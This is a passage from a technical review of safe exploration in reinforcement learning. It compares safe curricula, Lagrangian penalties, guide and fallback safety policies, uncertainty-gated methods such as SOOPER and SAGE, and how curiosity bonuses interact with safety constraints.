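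Suppose the hazard covers the middle of the map, the current practice goal is at (0, −8) and the target is at (0, 8). A goal in the middle of the hazard, at (0, 0), is 8 units from the target. A goal halfway up the safe right-hand side, at (8, 0), is about 11.3 units away. If the agent can reach both, CURROT favors the one in the hazard. That goal is also closer to the start, so the agent loses less reward on the way and passes the test V(x) ≥ ζ more easily.

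In Koprulu and colleagues' runs, CURROT put most of its early goals in the hazardous area. While the curriculum keeps setting goals there, the agent can either enter the hazard and be penalised by the learning algorithm, or stay out and fail the task.

### Counting the harm above the budget

To compare curricula, Koprulu and colleagues use constraint violation regret, averaging the cost over whatever tasks the curriculum has chosen:

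regret = Σₗ max(0, E[ C(πₗ, x) ] − D)

C(πₗ, x) is the expected cost of episode l's policy on task x, and E is the average over the curriculum's tasks at that point. Suppose an agent has 40 goals and enters the hazard once on the way to ten of them, at a cost of 0.25 each time. Ignoring discounting, its average cost is 10 × 0.25 / 40 = 0.0625. When D is zero, each episode adds 0.0625 to the regret, so 400 episodes add 25. If D were 0.1, the regret would be zero even though the agent entered the hazard just as often.

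Regret also covers only the tasks in the curriculum. An agent that only practised reaching a goal next to its starting point would have no regret but would learn nothing useful, so regret means little without the agent's final success rate on the target tasks.

### Safe tasks first, then useful ones

Koprulu and colleagues' own method, Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), keeps CURROT's two conditions and adds a limit on cost:

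C(π, x) ≤ D̃ for every task x in p

This limit, D̃, applies to each task separately, whereas the budget D applies to the average. In safety-maze, D̃ was 0.25, so a practice task could involve a small violation even though the budget was zero.

An untrained agent is unlikely to meet both the reward limit and the cost limit, so SCG begins by looking only for tasks the agent can attempt at low cost. The agent tries a batch of 40 tasks. SCG counts a task as safe if its cost was no higher than the median cost on a running list of successful tasks. Suppose the list contains four tasks with costs of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The median is 0.375, so the first two count as safe. They lie 0.375 and 0.125 below the median, which gives them weights of 75% and 25%. SCG scatters possible goals around these two tasks in those proportions, and the next tasks must stay close to those goals. This phase ends when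 the median cost has fallen to D̃.

SCG then repeats the search with reward in place of cost, favouring tasks on which the agent earns more than the median reward, until the median reaches ζ. After that, a task counts as successful only if it meets both the cost and reward limits, and SCG moves the tasks towards the target in the same way as CURROT. In the most difficult domain, the weights shifted gradually over ten rounds from cost alone to three parts cost and one part reward.

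In safety-maze, SCG began with wide-tolerance goals along the bottom row, then moved them up the right-hand side and narrowed the tolerance. Some of these goals lay on hazards or walls, but the agent could get close enough without entering either. SCG had no map of the hazard, so it learned the safe route from the costs that agents incurred, which required some accidents.

### Results in three simulated worlds

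Besides safety-maze, Koprulu and colleagues used safety-goal, in which a simulated car drives to a goal among pillars and hazards, and safety-push, in which the agent must push a box to the goal and can get trapped in a dead end. They ran each method ten times in safety-maze and five times in each of the others, for 1.5 to 3 million steps.

They compared SCG with five existing curricula, including CURROT and ALP-GMM, which chooses tasks by learning progress. They also built two simple safe versions of CURROT. One limited the cost of each task but not the reward, and the other subtracted the cost from the reward. They trained some other agents on the target tasks from the beginning. All the agents learned with PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning that raises the penalty for cost while the agent exceeds its cost limit.

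SCG was the only method whose typical agent finished with zero cost and the highest success rate in all three domains. In each domain, SCG also had the lowest regret among the methods that met both criteria there. Limiting the comparison to those methods matters, as the safety-maze results show.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Regret in safety-maze | Final behaviour on the target tasks |
|---|---|---|
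| No curriculum | Lowest | Unreliable |
| CURROT with a limit on cost only | Similar to SCG or lower | Success varied between runs |
| CURROT with cost subtracted from reward | Similar to SCG or lower | Success varied between runs |
| SCG | Lower than CURROT | Safe and successful |
| CURROT | High | Safe and successful |
| ALP-GMM | Rose very quickly | Failed |

Agents trained without a curriculum had the fewest violations in this maze. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that training directly on the target tasks can make an agent too cautious to learn them. This is plausible because the agent loses a point at every step, wherever it goes, until it finds the goal. An agent that has never found a distant goal has no reason to leave its corner, where it has no accidents. In the other two domains, agents without a curriculum had some of the highest regrets, so training directly on the target tasks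 isn't a dependable way to be safe.

The ALP-GMM result is relevant to the earlier example of a robot that practised mostly on the stairs because it was improving fastest there. In safety-push, ALP-GMM's agents did about as well at the task as CURROT's but were less safe. The agents had no curiosity bonus, and only the program choosing their tasks used learning progress. Still, these experiments show that choosing tasks by learning progress can produce many safety violations when the rule for choosing them ignores safety.

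A good record in training doesn't mean an agent is ready for the target tasks. Koprulu and colleagues also calculated the regret each agent would have had if tested on the target tasks throughout training. In safety-maze, this cumulative regret took longest to level off for SCG's agents, because SCG moves on only when the agent behaves safely. An SCG agent deployed before the curriculum ended might have had accidents despite its good training record.

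The finished agents were safe on individual goals as well as on average. When tested at locations across the target area with the narrowest tolerance, they reached every goal at zero cost except some just above the hazardous area in safety-goal.

### Which parts of SCG matter

Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in safety-push with parts removed, running each version five times. The version without either search phase, which applied both limits from the start, had the highest regret and the lowest success rate. The version without only the safety phase had slightly higher regret than the full method, but several of its trained agents were unsafe on the target tasks. The version without only the reward phase matched the full method's low regret but learned a little more slowly.

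These results support an easy start more strongly than they support putting safety before reward. Either search phase alone prevented most of the extra violations. Starting with safety mattered more for how the agents behaved afterwards.

SCG is also sensitive to its settings. Halving the cost limit D̃ from 1 to 0.5 in safety-push lowered the regret in some runs, but results varied much more and several agents incurred costs on the target tasks. A stricter curriculum didn't reliably produce a safer agent. Making the shift from cost to reward twice as fast or twice as slow lowered the success rate. As with CISR's teacher, finding good settings takes trial runs, and the final run's regret doesn't include the accidents in those trials.

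A poor choice of learning algorithm doesn't seem to explain why agents did worse without a curriculum. Koprulu and colleagues tried three other constrained algorithms on the target tasks of safety-push, and all three had high regret and failed to learn the task properly in several runs.

SCG's developers acknowledge two limits. The method doesn't guarantee how much regret an agent will have by the end of training, and if its starting tasks are dangerous, it may need many rounds to find safe ones. They suggest combining it with a learning algorithm that does guarantee safety. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) instead chooses training scenarios to obtain a probabilistic guarantee. In tests on a pole balanced on a cart and a four-legged simulated robot, its guarantees were mostly better than those of the other methods,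 with little loss of reward. But each test started from an agent that had already trained for 100,000 episodes without a curriculum, so the method doesn't address accidents early in training.

### Sequences designed by hand

SCG generates its tasks automatically, but a person who understands the hazards can write the sequence directly. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) built seven navigation tasks in which an agent must reach a goal among hazards. Each task introduced one new difficulty, such as a hazard on the straight line to the goal. An agent that drives through the centre of a hazard exceeds the cost limit, which was set at 5.

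The agent moved to the next task after 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 700,000 steps. Later tasks got more time because they were harder. Toonen and Simão moved the agent on before it had perfected a task, to save time and because an agent too well adapted to an easy task may behave unsafely in the next one.

In the first experiment, the fifth task was the target. Agents with the curriculum spent the first 100,000 of their million training steps on the four easier tasks, while the others trained only on the target. The experiment tested six constrained algorithms both ways. With the curriculum, most had lower regret and about the same return, although the final cost was higher in two cases.

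Without the curriculum, only two of the constrained algorithms had lower regret than PPO, which ignores cost, but with the curriculum most of them did. Like Simmer's agents, these agents learn which actions are costly by taking them, and starting with easier tasks lets them learn this where there is less to hit.

Toonen and Simão then based each agent's advancement on its behaviour. In a set number of 1,000-step training periods, the agent had to complete an episode with an expected cost of at most β times the limit. If β were 0.8, for example, the expected cost would have to be 4 or less. A value above 1 would let agents advance sooner but with less evidence that they were safe.

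For agents using PPO-Lagrangian, this adaptive curriculum led to lower regret than the fixed schedule or no curriculum on each of the three hardest target tasks. Most of the improvement came from a smaller initial spike in cost. The return was slightly lower than without a curriculum. On the hardest target, agents in each of the three groups reached the goal within the cost limit in fewer than a third of test episodes, so the adaptive curriculum made training safer but did not make agents good at the task.

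An adaptive curriculum can also hold an agent back indefinitely. Most agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, or with an algorithm that ends the episode at the cost limit, eventually reached the target task. Many agents trained with the other two algorithms never did, and they avoided its hazards only because they never attempted it. Toonen and Simão propose setting a better fixed schedule based on when successful agents moved on. This would bring every agent to the target task, but it would also advance agents that weren't ready, which was the problem with AdaLam's schedule.

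### Harder levels of the same game

Two sets of safety tests with built-in difficulty levels provide another check on hand-designed sequences, but they measure whether agents are better by the end of training, not whether they have fewer accidents during it.

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks in the video game Doom, each with three levels. The agent sees only the screen. In Remedy Rush, it collects items that restore health and avoids poison. In Collateral Damage, it stands still and fires rockets at fast-moving enemies without hitting neutral bystanders. They trained one agent for 100 million steps on each level in turn and another for 300 million steps on Level 3 alone. Both used PPOPID, a variant of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts the penalty for unsafe behavior more responsively. The table also includes their main experiment, in which they trained PPOPID on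 Level 3 for 500 million steps.

| Task | Training | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Level 3 only, 300 million steps | 6.65 | 3.89 |
| Remedy Rush | Level 3 only, 500 million steps | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| Remedy Rush | All three levels, 300 million steps | 18.82 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | Level 3 only, 300 million steps | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Collateral Damage | Level 3 only, 500 million steps | 14.51 | 4.97 |
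| Collateral Damage | All three levels, 300 million steps | 15.32 | 5.22 |

In Remedy Rush, the curriculum nearly tripled the reward, and direct training didn't catch up even with 200 million more steps. In Collateral Damage, the curriculum raised the reward by about a third, but longer direct training closed most of that gap, so the curriculum mainly saved time.

The final costs hardly support the idea that the curriculum made agents safer. In Remedy Rush the cost rose from 3.89 to 4.90, and in Collateral Damage it barely changed. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the easier levels kept agents from becoming too cautious, so the agents used more of their allowed cost and earned more reward. The researchers had picked these two tasks because PPOPID did much worse at the higher levels, which left a lot of room for improvement.

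A later set of tests included a task where the same approach failed. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) simulated robots on graphics processors, which let them train agents for 500 million steps at a time. In one version, they divided the steps equally among three levels. In another, called safety transfer, the agent trained on Level 3 for half of its steps with no limit on cost, then continued with a constrained algorithm. They compared both with constrained training on Level 3 from the start. The cost limit was 25 per episode.

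| Task | Effect of the curriculum | Effect of safety transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: drive to goals among hazards | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach: reach a target with a robot arm among hazards | Better, except with PPOPID | Over the cost limit, except with FOCOPS |
| Walker Pathway: walk without stepping on hazards | Better | Better |
| Humanoid Height: move forward under a low ceiling | Better | No improvement |

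The benefit depended on the algorithm as well as the task. PPOPID gained a great deal from a curriculum in Remedy Rush, but in Reacher Reach it was the only algorithm that gained nothing. In Point Goal, where the order of tasks didn't help, the choice of algorithm made a large difference. When trained directly on Level 3, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 7.0 and P3O, another constrained algorithm, earned 56.0, both within the cost limit.

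The lack of improvement in Point Goal is probably not due to chance. With ten runs at Level 1, the margin of error for the average score was about 5% in Point Goal and about 30% in Walker Pathway. If Level 3 is similar, the result in Point Goal is more certain than the improvement in Walker Pathway. Averaged over all eight tasks in CRAX, the margin was about 22% with five runs and about 40% with three. Small differences in experiments with five runs, including most of those with SCG and HASARD, therefore deserve some caution.

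Safety transfer reverses the usual order by starting the agent on the most dangerous level and introducing the cost limit afterwards. It helped only in Walker Pathway. On Level 3 of that task, agents trained with no limit finished with a cost of 36.7, not far above the allowed 25, compared with 53.8 in Humanoid Height, 105.6 in Reacher Reach and 192.7 in Point Goal. Unsafe habits may therefore be easier to correct when they exceed the limit only slightly, although four tasks are too few to establish this. In Walker Pathway, direct training with PPO-Lagrangian made agents too cautious. Their cost was only 14.8 and they earned less than a fifth of the reward that unconstrained agents did, which left room for more risk that safety transfer helped agents use.

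Final costs can hide violations that happened earlier in training. In another CRAX task, Humanoid Velocity, a robot has to walk without exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained algorithms throughout training at Level 1. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it along the way, and P3O's average excess over the whole of training was larger than the limit itself. They didn't report a similar comparison for the curriculum. The direct evidence that ordering tasks reduces accidents during training therefore comes from Koprulu and colleagues and from Toonen and Simão, who all used fairly simple navigation tasks.

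### What a curiosity bonus might change

In safety-maze, the hazard is present from the first task, and the curriculum protects the agent only by placing the goals away from it. This can be enough for an agent with a task reward, because it loses a point at every step and so has a reason to go straight to the goal. A curious agent also has a reason to explore, which may lead it to the hazard.

Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 10/√n on its n-th visit to a patch of the hazard, and that stepping in and out again takes two extra steps, which lose it 2 points in total. The detour is then worthwhile for the first 24 visits, as long as the agent hasn't yet learned to expect a penalty. Each new patch restarts the count, as each new ledge did, and moving the goal doesn't change the calculation.

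A curriculum for a curious agent would therefore have to control both what the agent can reach and what it is trying to reach. Toonen and Simão's early tasks come closer to this because they change the hazards. But a hazard missing from the first tasks will attract a curious agent even more when it appears, like the stairs in the earlier example.

The novelty bonus could also distort the choice of tasks. SCG and CURROT use an agent's reward to determine whether it has mastered a task. Suppose the lowest acceptable reward is 0.6, and an agent earns 0.3 from the task and 0.5 from novelty. Its total of 0.8 counts as success even though it has barely learned the task. Once the bonus falls to 0.1, the total is 0.4 and the same task counts as a failure, although the agent is no worse at it. A designer could avoid this by training the agent on the combined reward but judging its mastery only by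 extrinsic reward and cost.

Some curricula already keep these signals apart. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), a network learns to predict how much unsafe behaviour lies ahead of a walking robot, and its predictions determine which conditions the robot trains in next. Neither the robot's reward nor its policy objective penalises unsafe behaviour. The robot learns from a task reward rather than from curiosity, but because the curriculum doesn't change that reward, the same method could in principle choose conditions for a curious agent. It would have to work against the agent's incentives, though, since nothing in the reward would make danger less attractive.

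In safety-maze, the agents trained without a curriculum were safe partly because some of them didn't explore enough to find the goal. A curiosity bonus helps agents find rare rewards, so with one, more of them might learn the task, but they would also be more likely to enter the hazard on the way. None of these experiments included an agent with a curiosity bonus, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

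A designer could try to offset the attraction of new hazards by using visit counts to penalize danger instead of rewarding novelty. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give an agent a memory of the unsafe states it has visited and add an "intrinsic cost" based on an estimated count of visits to those regions. The method is meant to correct constrained algorithms' tendency to underestimate future cost, and it greatly reduced violations during training while agents performed about as well as before. Those agents learned from task rewards, without a curiosity bonus. If a bonus were added, an agent's first visit to an unfamiliar kind of hazard would earn it in full and incur little or no intrinsic cost, because the memory contains only dangers the agent has already met.

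## Can curiosity operate inside safety constraints?

A curious agent can still make detours for novelty when a designer chooses its goals. The designer can instead let it explore freely within a limit on harm, by using intrinsic reward in a constrained Markov decision process with a safety budget D. But an untrained agent doesn't know which actions are harmful, so it has to learn this from its own accidents unless people supply the knowledge beforehand.

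### A changing price on harm

PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm in Koprulu and colleagues' maze, learns from accidents. It uses the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a price λ, called the multiplier, on each unit of cost. The agent learns to maximise

J(π) − λ·(C(π) − D)

where J(π) is the policy's expected reward and C(π) its expected cost. After each round of training, the program raises the price if the measured cost was above the budget and lowers it if the cost was below:

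λ ← max(0, λ + α·(C − D))

The step size α controls how fast the price moves. Suppose α is 0.05, the budget D is 2, the current price is 0.5, and the robot's latest episodes had an average cost of 12. The new price is

0.5 + 0.05 × (12 − 2) = 1.0

Suppose visiting a ledge earns 0.8 in curiosity reward and has an expected safety cost of 1. Under the old penalty weight of 0.5, the visit was worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Under the new weight of 1, it is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If the average cost then drops to 1, the weight falls slightly, to 0.95. The designer still has to choose the cost budget, but doesn't have to guess the right penalty weight, as the earlier ledge calculation required.

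However, the penalty rises only after harm has happened. If the robot averages a cost of 12 over its first hundred episodes, it exceeds its budget by 1,000 units in total, and becoming safe later doesn't undo that harm. The agent also applies the penalty to its own predictions of cost, which are poor until it has had some accidents. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, note that a common Lagrangian algorithm finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then. Even the final policy only has to keep its average cost within a limit, so it may still take a few unsafe actions in an episode.

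Curiosity makes the timing worse because novelty bonuses are highest at the start of training, when a multiplier that starts low has had no time to rise. The multiplier can also fall too far later on. If the robot in the example has no accidents for ten updates, λ drops by 0.1 at each one and reaches zero. The robot then receives no penalty for harm until a new hazard, with its full novelty bonus, has caused enough accidents to raise λ again.

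### A guide that explores before the task is known

Yang and colleagues let the early accidents happen where they do little damage. They assume that designers have a controlled environment, such as a laboratory or simulator, where an agent may behave unsafely. There they train an agent called the guide, which receives a signal for unsafe behavior but no task reward, because the task is still unknown. Later, in the real environment, the guide helps a second agent, the student, learn the actual task without exceeding the safety budget.

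The guide explores under a cost limit without a task reward. It is rewarded only for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions. Yang and colleagues intend the distance reward to draw the guide towards new states, but it is a crude form of curiosity because it doesn't depend on whether the guide has been somewhere before. A robot driving in circles at full speed would get the same distance reward as one crossing new ground. The researchers acknowledge that this reward doesn't explicitly promote exploration, but found that it greatly improved exploration in practice when combined with varied actions.

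The student learns from a task reward under the same kind of cost limit, with an extra term for acting as the guide would:

r + λ·log π_guide(a | s)

λ is the Lagrangian multiplier. Suppose that near a hazard the guide would brake with probability 0.5 and accelerate with probability 0.01. At λ = 1, accelerating is the better choice for the student only if it brings about 3.9 more task reward than braking. At λ = 0.1, an extra 0.39 is enough. The student therefore imitates the guide closely while the student's costs are too high, and less closely as they fall.

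Imitation takes time to learn, so the guide also takes control directly. In the control-switch version, the student begins every episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of it after the first step that incurs a cost. In the linear-decay version, the probability that the guide acts falls on a fixed schedule. Because much of the data comes from the guide, the program re-weights each action by how likely the student would have been to choose it.

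Yang and colleagues tested the method in three Safety Gym worlds, where a robot must reach a goal. The simplest had one hazard in a fixed place. The next had four hazards and four vases in fixed places, but the goal moved between episodes. The hardest had eight hazards and a vase, and everything moved between episodes. The researchers ran each method ten times.

Of the seven methods compared, only two stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all three worlds. One was control-switch, whose student learned to act safely alone. The other relied on an expert that already knew the target task, and its student was not safe without the expert. Two constrained algorithms that started from scratch exceeded the limit early on and never became safe in the hardest world. Training them on the guide's reward first didn't make them safe and sometimes did harm, even though they could observe the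 goal during that period and the guide couldn't. This was probably because they adapted badly when the reward changed.

Linear-decay failed to keep the agent safe in the two harder worlds. The result with AdaLam was similar, and there too a schedule withdrew a safe controller whether or not the agent was ready. Control-switch instead responds to what the agent does.

Other tests changed one part of the method at a time. A guide trained only to vary its actions was safe but explored a smaller area, and its students needed more experience to find good policies. When only the guide collected data, training was safe but the student didn't learn a safe and successful policy. A student that collected all the data itself eventually became safe but broke the safety limit early in training. So the guide's curiosity affected how fast the student learned, and its interventions prevented early violations.

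Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the real one, under three assumptions: actions are the same in both environments, the budget in the controlled environment is no higher than in the real one, and any policy has the same expected cost in both. The proof covers the guide acting alone. The mixture of guide and student is supported only by experiments, and control-switch always lets the student make the first unsafe move. That is acceptable when a robot may touch a few hazards per episode, but not when the first touch destroys it. The results also leave out the guide's own accidents, which Yang and colleagues justify on the grounds that one guide can help with many tasks.

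### A safety policy that takes over before the accident

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) presents a method meant to intervene before the first mistake. It suits machines that fail if they do nothing, such as a cart balancing a pole or a hovering drone, which an emergency stop would not save. The learning agent has no curiosity bonus. It receives a random goal position and a reward of 1 for reaching it, and it can rescore failed attempts against other goals, as Forestier and colleagues' robot does.

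In the first phase, a safety policy trains in a simulator that can start it in any state, including dangerous ones. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a set of stable states, such as those with the pole nearly upright and moving slowly. It also receives a continuous measure of how close it is to failure. In the second phase, the safety policy stays fixed while a new policy learns to reach goals.

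To decide which policy acts, a program estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to return to stability. The estimate comes from the safety policy's expected reward. If it earns nothing for T steps and 1 per step from then on, its discounted total is

γᵀ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, a total of 49.5 therefore corresponds to 70 steps. The program predicts a range of outcomes and averages the worst 10%. If the predicted margin from failure is too small, it sets the estimate to the maximum episode length.

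For the cart, the safety policy takes over when the estimate exceeds 70 steps, and gives control back only when the goal-reaching policy's next action would keep the estimate below 30. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the policies from constantly swapping control.

In 12 runs of 500,000 steps each, the protected cart agents made at most 27 mistakes, and in nine runs of a million steps each, the protected drone agents made at most seven. Some runs had none. Ordinary goal-reaching agents made far more mistakes, but they reached about 98% of their goals on the cart, compared with 70% for the protected agents. Some of the cart's goals lay near the ends of the track, where the safety policy intervened. On the drone, average success was almost the same with and without protection.

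The thresholds determined much of the trade-off between safety and reaching goals. On the cart, agents with both thresholds set to 30 made no mistakes but reached few goals. With both at 70, they reached more goals but made many mistakes. On the drone, equal thresholds worked best and a gap between them made the agent less safe, so settings that work on one machine don't reliably carry over to another.

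All the cart's mistakes happened while the safety policy was in control, which means the program noticed the danger too late. One pretrained safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a single run. Before a typical failure, the networks that estimated risk disagreed strongly, a sign that the safety policy had practised too little in such states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest rewarding the safety policy for seeking out such disagreement during pretraining. This would use curiosity to find gaps in the agent's knowledge of safety in the simulator, where falling is harmless.

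The method assumes that the machine behaves much the same everywhere. For example, a drone that can steady itself at one end of a room can probably do so at the other. The method offers no formal guarantee, and a gust of wind that was not in the simulator could invalidate its estimates.

### Permission that grows with knowledge

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) combines a curiosity bonus with a guarantee of safety during learning. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a safe but cautious policy, called the policy prior, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. The agent also learns a model of its environment and estimates how uncertain that model is about each action.

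Before the agent acts, SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + predicted future cost + penalty for uncertainty < D

The model predicts the cost of the agent taking its intended action and then handing control to the prior. If the cost already incurred in the episode, the predicted cost and an uncertainty penalty together reach the budget, the prior acts instead. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 6, the model predicts 2 more, and the uncertainty penalty is 3. The total is 11, so the prior takes control. After the agent has gathered data from similar actions, the penalty might fall to 1, which would bring the total to 9 and let the agent proceed. Learning about the environment therefore allows the agent to take more actions under the same budget.

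The agent plans its behaviour in simulated episodes in its own model, where mistakes do no damage. It maximises the task reward plus a curiosity bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. The bonus encourages it to look for better ways to do the task and to gather data that makes more policies provably safe. Without that data, the agent could get stuck with the best policy it is currently allowed to use, even if a better one would turn out to be safe. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from there, so it learns to avoid triggering the prior if it can do better safely.

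ActSafe, a 2025 method by some of the same researchers, separates these aims. Its agent first explores, with no task reward, to expand the set of policies it knows to be safe, then looks for the best policy among them. According to Wendl and colleagues, ActSafe guarantees safety throughout and a nearly optimal policy at the end, but the agent may perform the task very badly while it explores.

SOOPER's guarantee covers performance along the way too. With high probability, its expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and the total reward it loses compared with the best safe policy over N episodes grows no faster than

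Γ^(7/2)·√N

ignoring constants. Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If it grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

The proofs assume much advance knowledge. The prior must satisfy the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. The environment's behaviour, rewards and costs must change gradually at rates with known limits, and its randomness must take a simple form. The model must also be well calibrated, meaning that the truth lies within its stated range of uncertainty. In practice, Wendl and colleagues measure uncertainty by the disagreement among a group of neural networks. They found this reliable in their experiments, but the proofs don't show that such networks are calibrated.

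SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks, with five runs per task and a prior trained under slightly wrong physics. It was the only one of four methods to stay within the safety budget in every task, and it performed at least as well as any other safe method. It also worked when the agent saw only small greyscale images. SOOPER then trained a physical remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres, using a prior from a simulator. The agent stayed within the safety budget throughout training and finished with about twice the prior's reward.

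These results are the best evidence so far that an agent with a curiosity bonus can learn safely on a physical machine. But the task was small, and the limit applied to expected cost, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an occasional crash. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limits on individual dangerous states as open problems, and a robot that can't recover from a fall would need both.

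### Paying the agent to follow the edge of the known

The three remaining methods treat unfamiliarity differently. The first, *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), encourages the agent to seek unfamiliarity, but only up to a point. It rewards the agent for moving along the boundary between the region its simulator models well and the region where it is unreliable.

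Let U(s) be the simulator's uncertainty at state s, and let U_mid be the level that the designer considers informative but still recoverable. A step Δ from one state to the next earns

tanh(U_mid − U)·⟨∇U, Δ⟩ + (1 − |tanh(U − U_mid)|)·⟨W∇U, Δ⟩

The gradient ∇U points towards greater uncertainty, and W rotates it 90 degrees. The angle brackets measure how far the step goes in each direction. The first term therefore rewards the agent for moving towards the boundary from either side, and the second rewards it for moving along it.

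Suppose the gradient has length 1 and each step has length 0.1. When U is one unit below U_mid, the agent receives a reward of 0.076 for a step towards greater uncertainty. When U is one unit above U_mid, it receives the same reward for a step towards lower uncertainty. At U_mid, it receives no reward for a step inwards or outwards, but 0.1 for a step along the boundary in the chosen direction.

Without the second term, the agent isn't rewarded for continuing to move. Roknilamouki and colleagues showed this with a simpler reward that was highest at the boundary. The agent went there and stayed near one spot, which they call parking. The agent was safe but collected little new information, much like the agent in a dark room.

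They tested the full reward in a two-dimensional square with an uncertain region in the middle, with and without a task reward. When the agent also had to reach a goal within 60 steps, its time near the boundary rose from about 10% early in training to over 75%. Its rate of unsafe moves, which took it too deep into the uncertain region, fell to zero in all five runs, and it reached the goal almost every time. It usually explored first and headed for the goal near the end.

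The policy learns only in the simulator and stays fixed while it collects data in the real world. People can therefore test its behaviour beforehand and use the new data to improve the simulator before training the next policy. But the method depends on knowing where the simulator is wrong. The theory assumes that U is never lower than the simulator's true error, and in the experiment, Roknilamouki and colleagues simply wrote down a formula for U. Neural networks can estimate uncertainty, but those estimates need checking and a safety margin before they can serve as an upper limit.

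The method also has no separate safety budget. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove a limit on how much time the best policy spends away from the boundary, but the limit weakens as the task reward for leaving grows. A valuable enough goal inside the uncertain region could therefore lead the agent to enter it. In spaces with more than two dimensions, there are also many ways to move along a boundary, and the agent may circle one small part of it forever.

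### Adding cost near remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues use an intrinsic cost that penalizes actions for their resemblance to past danger. Their agents have no curiosity bonus, but the method's measure of familiarity comes from curiosity research. The method corrects underestimates of future cost, which arise because agents choose among imprecise predictions.

An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated future cost tends to underestimate danger, even if its errors for each action average out. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, but the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. At least one estimate will be 8 three times out of four, so the agent expects a cost of 9 on average. With ten such actions, it expects almost exactly 8. When Gao and colleagues compared two constrained algorithms' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes,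 the estimates were consistently too low.

To calculate the intrinsic cost, the agent compares its current state with the ten most similar unsafe states in its memory:

c_i = √( Σ 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001) )

If all ten match the current state exactly, the intrinsic cost is about 3.2 before rescaling. At a distance of 0.1 from all of them it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The cost is therefore high near a remembered danger and falls quickly with distance. The program also adjusts the weight of this cost, raising it when the agent's predictions are too low and lowering it when they are too high.

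Gao and colleagues tested this in four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots ran under a speed limit. They gave each method six runs of ten million steps, with a cost limit of 25. In the running tasks, their agents stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with Simmer, which were about equally safe. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a fixed one that applied everywhere made agents perform worse, and raising that fixed cost from 3 to 5 led to more violations.

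This method needs less advance knowledge than the others, only a signal that correctly indicates when harm happens. But the agent has to have the unsafe experiences itself. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing recordings when accidents would do too much damage, as in driving.

### Using surprise to call for help

The third method, SAGE, uses prediction error to decide how readily an expert should take over a car, never to attract the agent through curiosity (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*). Like Cohen and colleagues' Mentee, it defers when a situation is unfamiliar.

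SAGE computes a signal called fear, which combines the predicted probability of a safety violation ĉ with the model's uncertainty σ̂:

F = β·ĉ + (1 − β)·σ̂

The expert takes over when fear exceeds a threshold

τ = τ_max − ρ·(τ_max − τ_min)

where ρ is near 0 if the model has recently predicted events well and near 1 if it has predicted them badly. Suppose the threshold can range from 0.4 to 0.8. On a familiar road with ρ = 0.1, it is 0.76, and a fear of 0.5 leaves the agent in control. On a surprising road with ρ = 0.9, it is 0.44, and the same fear brings in the expert.

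The agent learns from a task reward and a fear penalty, and a Lagrangian multiplier adjusts the penalty's weight. It also learns to imitate the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be much better than its own.

Hu and colleagues used 400 recorded traffic scenes for training and 100 for testing. They also made adversarial versions in which other cars behaved dangerously, for example by cutting in suddenly. The table shows results on the test scenes, averaged over five runs. SAC is a standard algorithm for learning from a task reward, and FNI-RL is an earlier method that also learns to predict danger.

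| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic | Success, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE had far fewer collisions, but it also had an expert to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how much the curiosity-based threshold contributed. A collision rate of 13.2% is still much too high for a real car, even in scenes designed to be difficult.

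In another experiment, the car trained on one route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to a second. Fear and takeovers rose after the switch and fell as the agent adapted, and its success rate dropped less than that of the other methods. The expert on the second route was a policy that had already trained there, so the route was new only to the agent. SAGE can detect when it needs help, but it can't ensure that the expert can handle the situation.

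The program also can't calculate prediction error, its measure of curiosity, until it has seen what happened, so the first surprising event can't lower the threshold in time to be avoided. Before that event, protection depends on the fear signal, which includes the model's uncertainty about what lies ahead.

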